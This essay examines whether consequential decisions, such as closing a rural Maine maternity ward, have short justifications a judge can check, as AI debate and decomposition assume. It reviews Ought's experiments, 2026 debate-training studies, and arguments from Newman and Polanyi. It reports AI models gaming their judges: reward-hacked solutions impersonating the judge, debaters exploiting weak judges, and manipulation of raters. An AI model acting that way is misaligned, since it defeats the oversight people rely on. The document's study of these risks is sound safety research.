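# Whether consequential real-world decisions have short justifications that a judge can check

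## What debate and decomposition require of a decision

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. The problem arises because developers train these systems by making high-scoring answers more likely, so the person or program that scores the answers must be able to tell good ones from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the score can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can watch a car and say whether it drives well. Neither can score an economic policy or the design of a transit system, because no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a proposal, and the results take years to arrive.

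A supervisor in that position could reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained hard on such a measure may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Rewarding whichever advice sounds best has the same problem.

Debate and decomposition are two proposals for making supervision easier. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the winner. In decomposition, also called factored cognition, people or models split a question into smaller ones, answer them separately and combine the answers. In both, the judge never has to assess the whole answer at once. Both assume that a good answer has a compact verifiable justification, meaning a series of steps that supports the decision, is short enough to present, and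 contains only steps the judge can check. Many answers in mathematics and programming have such a justification, but it is much less clear that decisions about hospitals, investments or the release of a new AI system do.

### How a debate proceeds

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two AI systems see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, but both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The game is used for training, and afterwards a user can take the opening answer without running a debate.

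"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, one of two debaters, says Alaska. A judge who hears only that cannot tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob, the other debater, says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that she thinks would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The game does not end when the judge feels confident, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

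The exchange leaves out many relevant points, including that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is warm and Americans need no passport to go there. These belong to the argument tree, which contains all the points, counterpoints and subclaims that bear on the answer. A debate follows one path through that tree. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because the switch concedes that Bali beats Alaska. The reason to trust a single path is that each debater picks the strongest line available, so a debate between strong opponents is evidence about the branches neither chose. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals can still learn which is better by counting the score at the end of their game. All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues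 treat as open to experiment.

Counting prime numbers shows how much work a judge can save by following a single path. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a billion, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false too. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After thirty halvings they disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. In all, the judge checks thirty additions and does one primality test, instead of testing about a billion numbers.

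Irving and colleagues generalised this using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. They considered a judge who can run only polynomial-time procedures, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, this judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with a proof that is quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Nearly all theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

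They also ran one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could switch digits midway. Fixing the claim at the start reduces the number of arguments a short exchange has to cover.

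### How decomposition proceeds

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, introduces decomposition with a thought experiment. Someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate tasks to 100 copies of themselves, each equally able and also limited to fifteen minutes. Each copy has 100 assistants too, who have 100 of their own, and so on. Most contributors do not know the overall question. Ought wanted to find out which problems such a group could solve.

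Christiano and colleagues worked through the question of which of two transit designs a city should build. The person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The worker who receives the cost question asks others about construction, maintenance, and how to trade money now against money later. The worker on construction asks for comparable projects and what they cost, then asks how this project differs from them. Whoever looks up the comparable projects sees nothing about bus routes or passengers. At each level, someone combines the answers and passes the result back up.

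Iterated amplification turns this into a way of training a model. A person takes a question, asks the current model subquestions, and assembles an answer from the replies. The model then learns to give the assembled answer directly. At first its replies are random, so the person has to answer without its help. The model learns to answer the simplest questions first, which lets the person handle slightly harder ones, and the model learns those next. In each round, the person and several copies of the model only need to do somewhat better together than one copy does alone. The trained model answers without asking subquestions, perhaps by a quite different method, and the tree of subquestions remains only in its training data.

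Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program did the splitting, so, as the researchers acknowledged, the experiment did not show whether people can split real questions.

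Debate requires less of the person than decomposition does in two ways. Suppose a judge who can compare two vacation spots has to pick the best of a thousand. A debate needs only two statements, because one debater names a place and the other names a better one if there is one. Splitting the same choice into pairwise comparisons takes a knockout tournament about ten rounds deep. In the basic form of amplification, a person must also think of the right subquestions, whereas a debater has an incentive to find the one that hurts the opponent's case.

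### A short proof, a short path and a short verdict

Saying that a decision "has a short justification" can mean any of three things, which place very different demands on the judge.

The simplest kind of justification is an argument that is short as a whole. A clear example is from July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces the conjecture to 1884 and its current form to 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first, so no two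 points can land in the same place.

The counterexample consists of three formulas in three variables. Checking it means confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the formulas was much harder. By Tao's count, 1,299 equations have to hold at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so brute force was very unlikely to work. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with a proof checker in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Anyone who repeats the calculation doesn't have to trust Fable, Alpöge or an opposing debater.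 The check is short partly because a single exception refutes a claim about all maps, whereas a proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every map.

The prime-counting debate has a different structure. Its tree has about a billion leaves, but any one path takes thirty steps, so the judge sees a transcript as brief as a short proof. But someone who reads it afterwards learns only that Bob chose to contest one particular number. If Bob is weak or colluding with Alice, thirty correct additions are no evidence about the other numbers, so the path is good evidence only if a capable opponent was looking for the flaw.

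Some judgments are reliable even though nobody can explain them with an argument. An experienced midwife may recognise that a labour is going wrong before she can say how she knows. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which a person shows in what they do but cannot fully state. Her verdict is a single sentence, and a judge may have excellent reasons to rely on it. But those reasons are about the midwife and do not show how the conclusion follows from the facts of the labour.

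### Closing a maternity ward

Consequential decisions tend to mix all of these. MaineHealth (2026), a hospital system in Maine, announced on 6 August 2026 that its Lincoln Hospital in Damariscotta would stop delivering babies on 18 December. Births will move to Mid Coast Hospital in Brunswick, while care before and after birth stays in Damariscotta. Such closures are common. *Financial challenges of providing obstetric services at rural US hospitals* (Busse, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports that 238 rural hospitals closed their maternity units between 2010 and 2022. CAI's *MaineHealth board votes to close Lincoln Hospital birthing unit* (2026) reports the officials' short justification, which was that about 130 births a year were too few and that the hospital could not keep stable staffing despite its efforts to recruit. Those two reasons depend on answers to four kinds of question.

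The decision depended partly on forecasts of whether births at Lincoln would keep rising, whether new doctors would come and stay, and how many women would fail to reach Brunswick in time. Births had risen from between 100 and 110 a few years earlier, according to the hospital's president, Cindy Wade, in the Portland Press Herald.

Judging whether a unit has "too few" births takes clinical expertise. Kozhimannil, Interrante and colleagues (2022), in *Rural Hospital Administrators’ Beliefs About Safety, Financial Viability, and Community Need*, asked administrators of rural hospitals how many births a year a unit needs for its clinicians to practise safely. The median answer was 200, but the middle half of the answers ran from 100 to 350, a range that includes Lincoln's 130. In *Feasibility issues impacting optimal levels of maternity care in rural communities*, rural clinicians in British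 Columbia said they did not see enough cases to feel comfortable performing caesareans. A count of births can inform this judgment about their own readiness, but it can't settle it.

Strategy covers what to do about the staffing. Wade said that obstetricians now want to be on call once every six to eight days, while Lincoln's small team needs them on call every four days, which puts off recruits. *Lincoln Hospital board to meet* (Lawlor, 2026) reported that some doctors proposed other staffing plans that would have kept the ward open. MaineHealth instead chose to run the two hospitals as one coordinated team. How well each plan would work depends on how doctors, nurses and patients would respond to it over several years.

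Weighing a more practised team against a longer drive requires a value judgement. One family in Michigan Public's *How a community in Maine is fighting to save their birthing center* (2026) faced a drive of an hour or more to the next hospital, perhaps in January snow. Opponents of the closure also objected that the county would have no local option for a caesarean, according to the Boothbay Register's *MaineHealth/Lincoln Hospital Board votes to close Miles Hospital's Labor & Delivery unit*. When Kozhimannil and colleagues asked hospitals that still delivered babies what most influenced the decision to continue, 64.6% named local need and 6.3% named clinical safety and training.

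These parts are hard to separate. Having few births reduces a unit's revenue and gives its staff less practice, and it makes recruiting harder. In Busse and colleagues' survey of closed units, 67% of respondents cited a shortage of physicians, 62% financial losses and 56% safety concerns from low numbers, so many must have given more than one reason. A worker given only the staffing question cannot answer it well without knowing what the workers on money and safety have concluded.

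### Four conditions

For debate or decomposition to defend a decision, four things must hold:

1. The steps exist.
2. The judge can check each one.
3. The judge can apply the rule that combines them.
4. The AI can find them at feasible cost.

The Jacobian counterexample shows that a decision can meet some of these requirements and fail another. From 1939 until 2026, nobody found the steps, even though they existed, any competent student could have checked them, and combining them required only the word "and".

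In Damariscotta the problem arises earlier. Some steps of the argument certainly exist, such as birth counts, staff rosters and driving times, but the claim that 130 births are too few may ultimately rest on clinicians' sense of their own readiness. At that point the debate has reached a leaf question, which the judge must answer without splitting it further, and a hospital trustee with no clinical training has little basis for answering it.

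Checking can also go wrong even when the steps are plain. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. One can estimate both rates for arithmetic, but it is hard to see how to estimate them for a claim such as "a fourth obstetrician would stay", which comes true or false only years later. Small error rates also accumulate. If a judge handles each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the judge will get through a sound twenty-step argument without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Debate avoids much of this because the judge rules on only one leaf, but the whole decision then depends on that ruling.

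Irving and colleagues thought that debate handles many lines of evidence perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines them, but they were unsure about other cases. The prime count fits, because it is a sum. The ward decision has no such formula, because nobody has settled how many extra minutes on the road a more practised team is worth. The transit example also lacks a formula, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that recombining its answers takes value judgments, which they hoped the model would learn from the person.

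The PSPACE result assumes debaters of unlimited ability, so it is easy to overlook how hard the steps are to find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate (2026)* argues for this reason that learning belongs at the centre of any theory of oversight. Bob can't point to the false half of Alice's range unless he knows how many primes that half really contains, and a debater may know that a long argument is wrong without being able to say where. Finding the steps in the ward decision takes more than computation, because the surest way to learn whether a different on-call rota would hold is to run it for a year or two while the ward stays open.

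## The case that important questions break into checkable steps

The case for debate starts from the claim that long arguments are usually long because they branch. A debate follows only one branch, so Irving and colleagues reasoned that it can stay short even when the full argument is long. A full argument for closing the maternity ward in Damariscotta might fill hundreds of pages on recruitment, driving times and surgical practice. If both debaters accept most of those pages, a hospital trustee has to read only the passage they dispute.

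The proposed way to shorten an argument in which each step builds on the one before is to halve the chain repeatedly, as in the prime count, so that a thousand steps take about ten cuts. The same method lets a judge check a very long computer simulation by checking one step of it, as long as nothing in the simulation is random. If it is random, a dishonest Alice can pick events that are each plausible but together are extremely improbable, and the judge can't detect this from any single step. Irving and colleagues left that problem open. It affects the ward decision too, because a five-year projection of who joins and leaves a small team of doctors is a sequence of chance events.

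### What has to be true

In debate, an explanation of a claim consists of smaller claims, plus the claim that together they imply the original one. Including that last claim lets an opponent attack the reasoning as well as the facts. Each smaller claim can have its own explanation, and repeating the process produces a tree. Debate can defend a correct answer if the judge can verify every leaf of at least one such tree, and the case for debate assumes that such a tree exists. Every leaf matters because the opponent will steer towards the hardest one. In the strict form of the game, a judge who is 80% sure of a leaf has not verified it, and the debater who relied on it loses. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, research on scalable oversight generally assumes that some way of certifying a correct answer exists.

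People already think by splitting problems, which is one reason to expect such trees. To multiply 23 by 14, most people work out 23 × 10 and 23 × 4 and add the results. Someone deciding whether to move to another city for a job soon asks what the rent would be and whether their partner could find work there. *What we do and why* (2019) describes Ought's aim of making AI useful for open-ended questions like this, including which career to pursue and which policies would curb climate change.

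But the habit of splitting problems is weaker evidence than it first appears. People can tell by introspection that they produce subproblems, but not whether another person could check the smallest ones. The answer to 23 × 10 comes to mind without any visible working, and so does the feeling that a prospective employer is hiding something.

A second reason for optimism is that lies are hard to keep consistent. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge, who could see only a single pixel from each of them. In their example, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie. In informal play the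 honest side usually won. This depended on having a photograph that could settle the last disagreement. The researchers noted that people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. A dispute about whether a doctor would stay in Damariscotta for five years is closer to the coin example, because the judge can't see the answer.

### Weak points and unanswerable questions

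Many decisions rest on several considerations at once, while a debate examines only one. Under the proposed solution, one debater summarises all the evidence, and the other can challenge any part of the summary and wins by showing a single flaw. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered. The one-flaw rule lets one path stand for a whole tree of arguments, but Irving and colleagues thought judges might find it unnatural. Suppose Alice wants to keep the ward open and makes a moving point about families driving through snow and a misleading one about costs. If Bob exposes the misleading point, the judge should rule for him but may still feel that Alice is right.

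The rule causes more trouble with diffuse evidence, where many weak considerations support a conclusion only when taken together. A slight rise in births, one promising applicant and a similar hospital's success might make a reasonable case for keeping a ward, though each is easy to dismiss alone. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that attacking a weak point succeeds only if the debater overstated it. If Alice gives the applicant a 30% chance of accepting, Bob gains nothing by showing that the applicant may refuse. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

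Even honest confidence levels don't show whether the points depend on each other. If the applicant's interest and the other hospital's success both depend on the same state subsidy, the two points together are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. Bob can point out the overlap, but the judge then has to decide how much it matters.

Debate also does not have to answer every question. A debater can win by arguing that a question is too hard, if the argument holds up. In the vacation example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Board games are a clearer example. If Alice says a game will take too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves, she and Bob can play it, with Alice delaying and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that she was wrong.

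This lowers the standard the method has to meet. Irving and colleagues accepted honest ignorance but thought successful lies could be disastrous. They saw that debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won, but developers would notice that. Developers might not notice a case in which Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob could not convince the judge of that. Admitting ignorance does more harm in some decisions than in others. A traveller can postpone a vacation, but a hospital board that cannot decide whether to close a ward has in effect chosen to keep it open.

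A related objection is that training a system to explain itself may leave it weaker than a system trained only to be right. Irving and colleagues replied that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, because a stronger system that gives them may be less trustworthy. They argued that waiting for systems that can explain themselves would still bring most of the benefit, if the delay is acceptable. This is a good reason to turn down some answers, but it gives no reason to think that the important answers have explanations. If they don't, people could lose a lot by turning them down.

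### What the judge may not be able to follow

The same researchers imagined a dispute over a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about only a single inference. For example, they might disagree about whether it follows that the free functor is unique, given that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice cannot switch her objection to another line, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake was.

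Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. A debate might run to 100 statements, while the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. In theory that is enough, just as an amateur can score a game of Go, but real people may make more mistakes when they judge this way. People also show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Possible remedies include taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably.

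The proof example works because mathematicians have defined "functor" so precisely that someone can reason with the word without understanding it. Nobody has defined a surgical team's readiness that precisely. Irving and colleagues noted that human reasoning routinely uses complex concepts that nobody can formalise. They added that some arguments may depend on methods unfamiliar to the judge, such as statistics for someone who knows nothing about probability. A debater would first have to persuade the judge that the method was sound, and that might be impossible. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the PSPACE result may not carry over to powerful but informal reasoning, the kind that most decisions about hospitals or investments involve.

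### Finding the steps

Another objection is that finding a good decomposition may be much harder than checking one. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by showing that the product of the primes on any finite list, plus one, has a prime factor that is not on the list. A student can check this in a minute, but one who knows only the original question may never think to ask about finite lists. If a claim has a million possible explanations and only one is easy, a worker who can examine a hundred at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

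In practice, people answer one question, learn something, and use it to ask a better one, rather than searching at random. This puts a tree of workers with an hour each at a further disadvantage. A person who spends years on a problem can revise the questions thousands of times, while each worker can do so only a few times and must pass on what they have learned in a short written message. If every answer adds to a person's understanding in proportion to what they already understand, progress compounds, and one long stretch of thought achieves far more than many brief ones. A worker could ask an assistant which subquestion to pursue next, but choosing it may be most of the work of solving the problem.

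The objection has less force against debate, because the debaters do the searching. Irving and colleagues noted that debate can work even when no human could come up with the right subquestions. Defenders of iterated amplification can also reply that its trees could be enormous. Each round of training adds roughly one level to the tree that the model imitates. If every worker consults two others, a tree with 99 levels below the top has about 10³⁰ workers, and at that scale even a crude search through possible decompositions might succeed. This assumes that the model loses little in each round of imitation.

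Both replies work for Euclid's proof, because an easy explanation exists and somebody only has to find it. They don't help when the judge cannot check the smallest steps a question breaks into, or when the answer depends on facts that do not exist yet.

### Ought's experiments with people

Between 2018 and 2019, Ought tested decomposition on human volunteers because the language models of the time could not do open-ended reasoning. In the trials that Ought (2018) describes, groups of seven to ten people worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants mostly had 90 seconds for each contribution. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, and the groups solved only a few across seven one-hour sessions.

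Ought also had people work on programming puzzles in relay, each for ten minutes before passing their notes to the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four, though some of the participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Ought treated these trials as practice in running experiments and concluded that decomposition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

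In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to evaluating them, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A judge had to say what a music critic thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one malicious, gave rival answers, and the judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who received another pair of rival answers. One such tree of questions ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never reached a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, as in debate. It reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

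The last experiment, reported in Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), produced the clearest numbers. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Participants saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgments.

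Participants who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument (about four steps per claim), the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and the settings relied on the most sceptical judgments of each step. Taking the median judgment and requiring it to exceed 75% gave an accuracy of 55%, barely better than calling every claim false. The experiment also didn't show that two levels worked better than one, the improvement that decomposition is supposed to bring.

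Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. None of the subclaims covered this difference. The second expert could not point that out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation can't show what a review leaves out. A debater who could argue freely would probably have caught the error.

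Indirect or ambiguous evidence, which contributed to six of the 12 cases in which judges rejected a true claim, is a harder problem to fix. One review, for example, described a patient woman who meets rudeness all day until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole conveys that the film is good, but no single sentence does. Ought hoped that larger trees would help but never tested them.

The experiment's setup probably favored the method in some ways. Each expert wrote both the claim and the argument for it, with instructions to choose claims that suited two levels. Many participants also saw several steps of the same argument. But mistakes that better experts might have avoided contributed to eight of the 12 wrongly rejected claims. Ought ended this work at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters, so the results cover only early attempts with small trees.

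### Debate training in 2026

Language models can now play both the debaters and the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on scores from another model.) When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

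Adding a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected a solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the correct answers. This result depended on limiting the critic's word count. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long replies. In a similar study by Wells and colleagues, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate training also made a model more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

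Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the correct answers. A critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge. So even in mathematics, a model that can tell whether a solution is right may be unable to convince a weaker judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training the models. On programming problems and visual logic puzzles, it helped the weaker judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no difference. The experiment is therefore evidence that a single good objection can help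 a judge, but it provides little evidence about whether a judge can follow a long path down an argument tree.

A program can check the answers to all these tasks, which is how the researchers knew when a judge was wrong. Kenton and colleagues cautioned that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgments or have no clearly correct answer, because a judge without an objective answer may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Elasky and colleagues want to use debate on fuzzy tasks, such as planning research or designing experiments, which lack clear criteria for success. They wrote that their results motivate, but do not establish, the idea that debate can break judgments about such tasks into smaller claims that a judge can assess more reliably.

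## The case that expert judgment is too diffuse to lay out

On the opposing view, many sound judgments rest on reasons that nobody can set out as a series of steps. John Henry Newman, an English theologian, defended this view in *An Essay In Aid Of A Grammar Of Assent* (1870), which is about how people can be certain of things they cannot prove.

### Newman's unwritten sum

In one of Newman's examples, someone gives a thoughtful Protestant a very short argument for joining the Catholic Church, which is that all Protestants have a duty to join and he is a Protestant. He can question the first premise by asking whether he has that duty if his conscience rejects some of the Church's doctrines, or if he lives where there are no priests. He can question the second by asking in what sense he is a Protestant at all. Each answer raises further questions, forming what debate researchers would now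 call an argument tree. None of these questions has a proof, only several probable arguments that are sufficient together but not individually. A judge who followed one path down the tree would therefore reach a single inconclusive consideration.

Newman thought that people settle such matters by "an unwritten summing-up", taking in the whole case at once. The considerations are too many to list and "too fine to avail separately". He compared this to telling two brothers apart, which someone who knows them well can do at a glance without being able to say which features distinguish them.

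Newman also pointed out that his readers were certain that Great Britain is an island, although their reasons looked weak when written down. They had learned it as children, every map showed it, nobody disputed it, and people took it for granted in the country's trade and politics. Few of them had met anyone who had sailed all the way around it. Newman thought their certainty was still rational, because the reasons they could write down were only part of what supported it.

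He called the ability to draw such conclusions well the illative sense. In the chapter *The Illative Sense*, he compared it to an artist's skill. It develops with practice and is specific to a subject, so a person may have it in history but not in philosophy. He accepted that there is no test of a conclusion about concrete facts beyond the illative sense, and that it gives people "no common measure between mind and mind".

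Barthold Niebuhr reconstructed the early Roman constitution largely from clues inside the surviving accounts, and wrote that he could "divine" some of his conclusions. George Lewis, who knew the same accounts, replied that a historian cannot claim a second sight that others lack. Much like the judge in a debate, Lewis could read all the evidence and follow every sentence, but he could not see why it supported Niebuhr's conclusions.

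### Clues that people use without noticing

Newman described this kind of judgment but did not explain why it is hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, offered an explanation in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). He distinguished focal awareness of the thing a person attends to from subsidiary awareness of the clues they rely on while attending to it. Someone who feels their way through the dark with a stick at first notices jolts against the palm. With practice, they feel the tip of the stick touching things instead. The jolts still reach the hand, but the person now uses them to attend to what the stick touches. In an earlier article, Polanyi concluded that people can say what they attend to but may be quite ignorant of what they merely rely on.

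Questioning an expert may therefore impair their judgment as well as produce a poor list of reasons. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers can become unable to play. If a midwife's alarm about a labour works in the same way, asking her to go through the signs one by one could weaken the judgment the questions are meant to test. Polanyi allowed that such losses are rarely complete.

Polanyi's experimental evidence came from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Even applying a written rule takes skill, which is why someone who has memorised a driving manual still has to learn to drive.

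The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a different reason for doubt in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that any belief may bear on any other, and that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. In Damariscotta, news about the state budget might change how seriously to take a doctor's interest in a job, which might change how strongly a small rise in births counts as evidence. If Fodor was right, nobody can tell in advance which distant facts a worker will need for a subquestion. A short argument may also leave out the background beliefs that made its steps persuasive to the expert.

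### The version for AI supervision

Christiano, who helped devise both debate and iterated amplification, came to a similar conclusion after trying debate on people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe experiments in which people argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or calculation, and this is the kind of knowledge that debate checks. The other is to learn from data and generalise, as people do when they recognise a pattern.

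They then wrote that experts have good grounds for 90% confidence far more often than they could write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies this confidence and that a layperson could verify at every step. Nobody has counted such situations, so this is an informed impression, though it comes from researchers who had hoped for the opposite.

The researchers attribute this to experts thinking with concepts that laypeople lack. These concepts keep an argument short, and it grows when the expert has to do without them. One honest physics argument, about an iceberg, had passed twenty nodes when only one branch had reached a question the judge could answer, even though physics should be a favourable case because its laws are written down. In the honest arguments that the researchers drew up, the judge also often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest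 side, and the researchers thought this was probably too much to ask.

Explaining the concept may not be enough either, because the expert's trust in it may come from experience. The discussion after the post gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another will stay clean. They may be right, but they have no argument that a judge could check.

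Barnes and Christiano also found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument in which neither side can find the error. They came to believe many important decisions have no supporting argument that is either small enough to check or robust enough to stay correct despite a few mistakes. If so, supervisors would have to restrict debates to arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find some reason to trust what a model has learned from data.

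### What companies show about splitting problems

Another objection to decomposition concerns how people work together. In a 2022 essay that he described as one-sided, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual problems. He gave the example of a business owner who knows no law writing a contract with a lawyer who does not know the business. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one. Companies would profit greatly from a general way to close this gap, and in his view nobody has found one.

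An engineer in the discussion gave an example that closely fits Fodor's claim. On hardware projects, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and for a chip problem it was sometimes to realise that the users needed something slightly different. A team of ten could handle this by constantly explaining things to one another. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

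Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a tree of AI workers would differ from a company because employees have their own aims, while every worker in the tree could be the same model, trained to do the task. Developers could therefore work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, and the tree could be far larger than any company. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation but thought researchers should test it on people now. He doubted that size would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He had also worked at start-ups of about twenty people who broadly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

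Ought's relay experiment on programming puzzles gives little reason to prefer Wentworth's view or Shah's, because both expected the relays to go badly. Wentworth took the poor results as confirmation of his view. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone. But Shah had predicted before the first relay that ten minutes would be nearly useless for a hard puzzle, and later said that thirty minutes per person would have made him significantly more optimistic.

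Someone else in the discussion suggested that the success of large organisations shows that dividing work helps, since nearly all the Y Combinator start-ups that had reached a value of $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that companies tend to hire after they become valuable, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He agreed that many problems can be divided well, as on assembly lines. But he argued that an AI alignment scheme that relies on dividing problems needs every subproblem to be divisible, so it fails if there is even one that people cannot divide without missing something crucial.

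As stated, this argument is too strong. Every decomposition tree ends in questions that aren't split further, and these do no harm if a worker can answer them in the time allowed. Decomposition fails only if a subproblem is too big for one worker, can't be split, and matters to the final answer. A project as large as solving alignment probably contains at least one such subproblem. But a supervisor can tolerate many of them by using decomposition for some decisions and accepting "I don't know" for others.

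### Four reasons a justification may be missing

These arguments all conclude that experts know things they cannot lay out, but they give four different reasons:

1. There are too many considerations to present.
2. The considerations involve concepts that the judge lacks.
3. Experts have no access to their own reasons.
4. No rule says how to combine the considerations.

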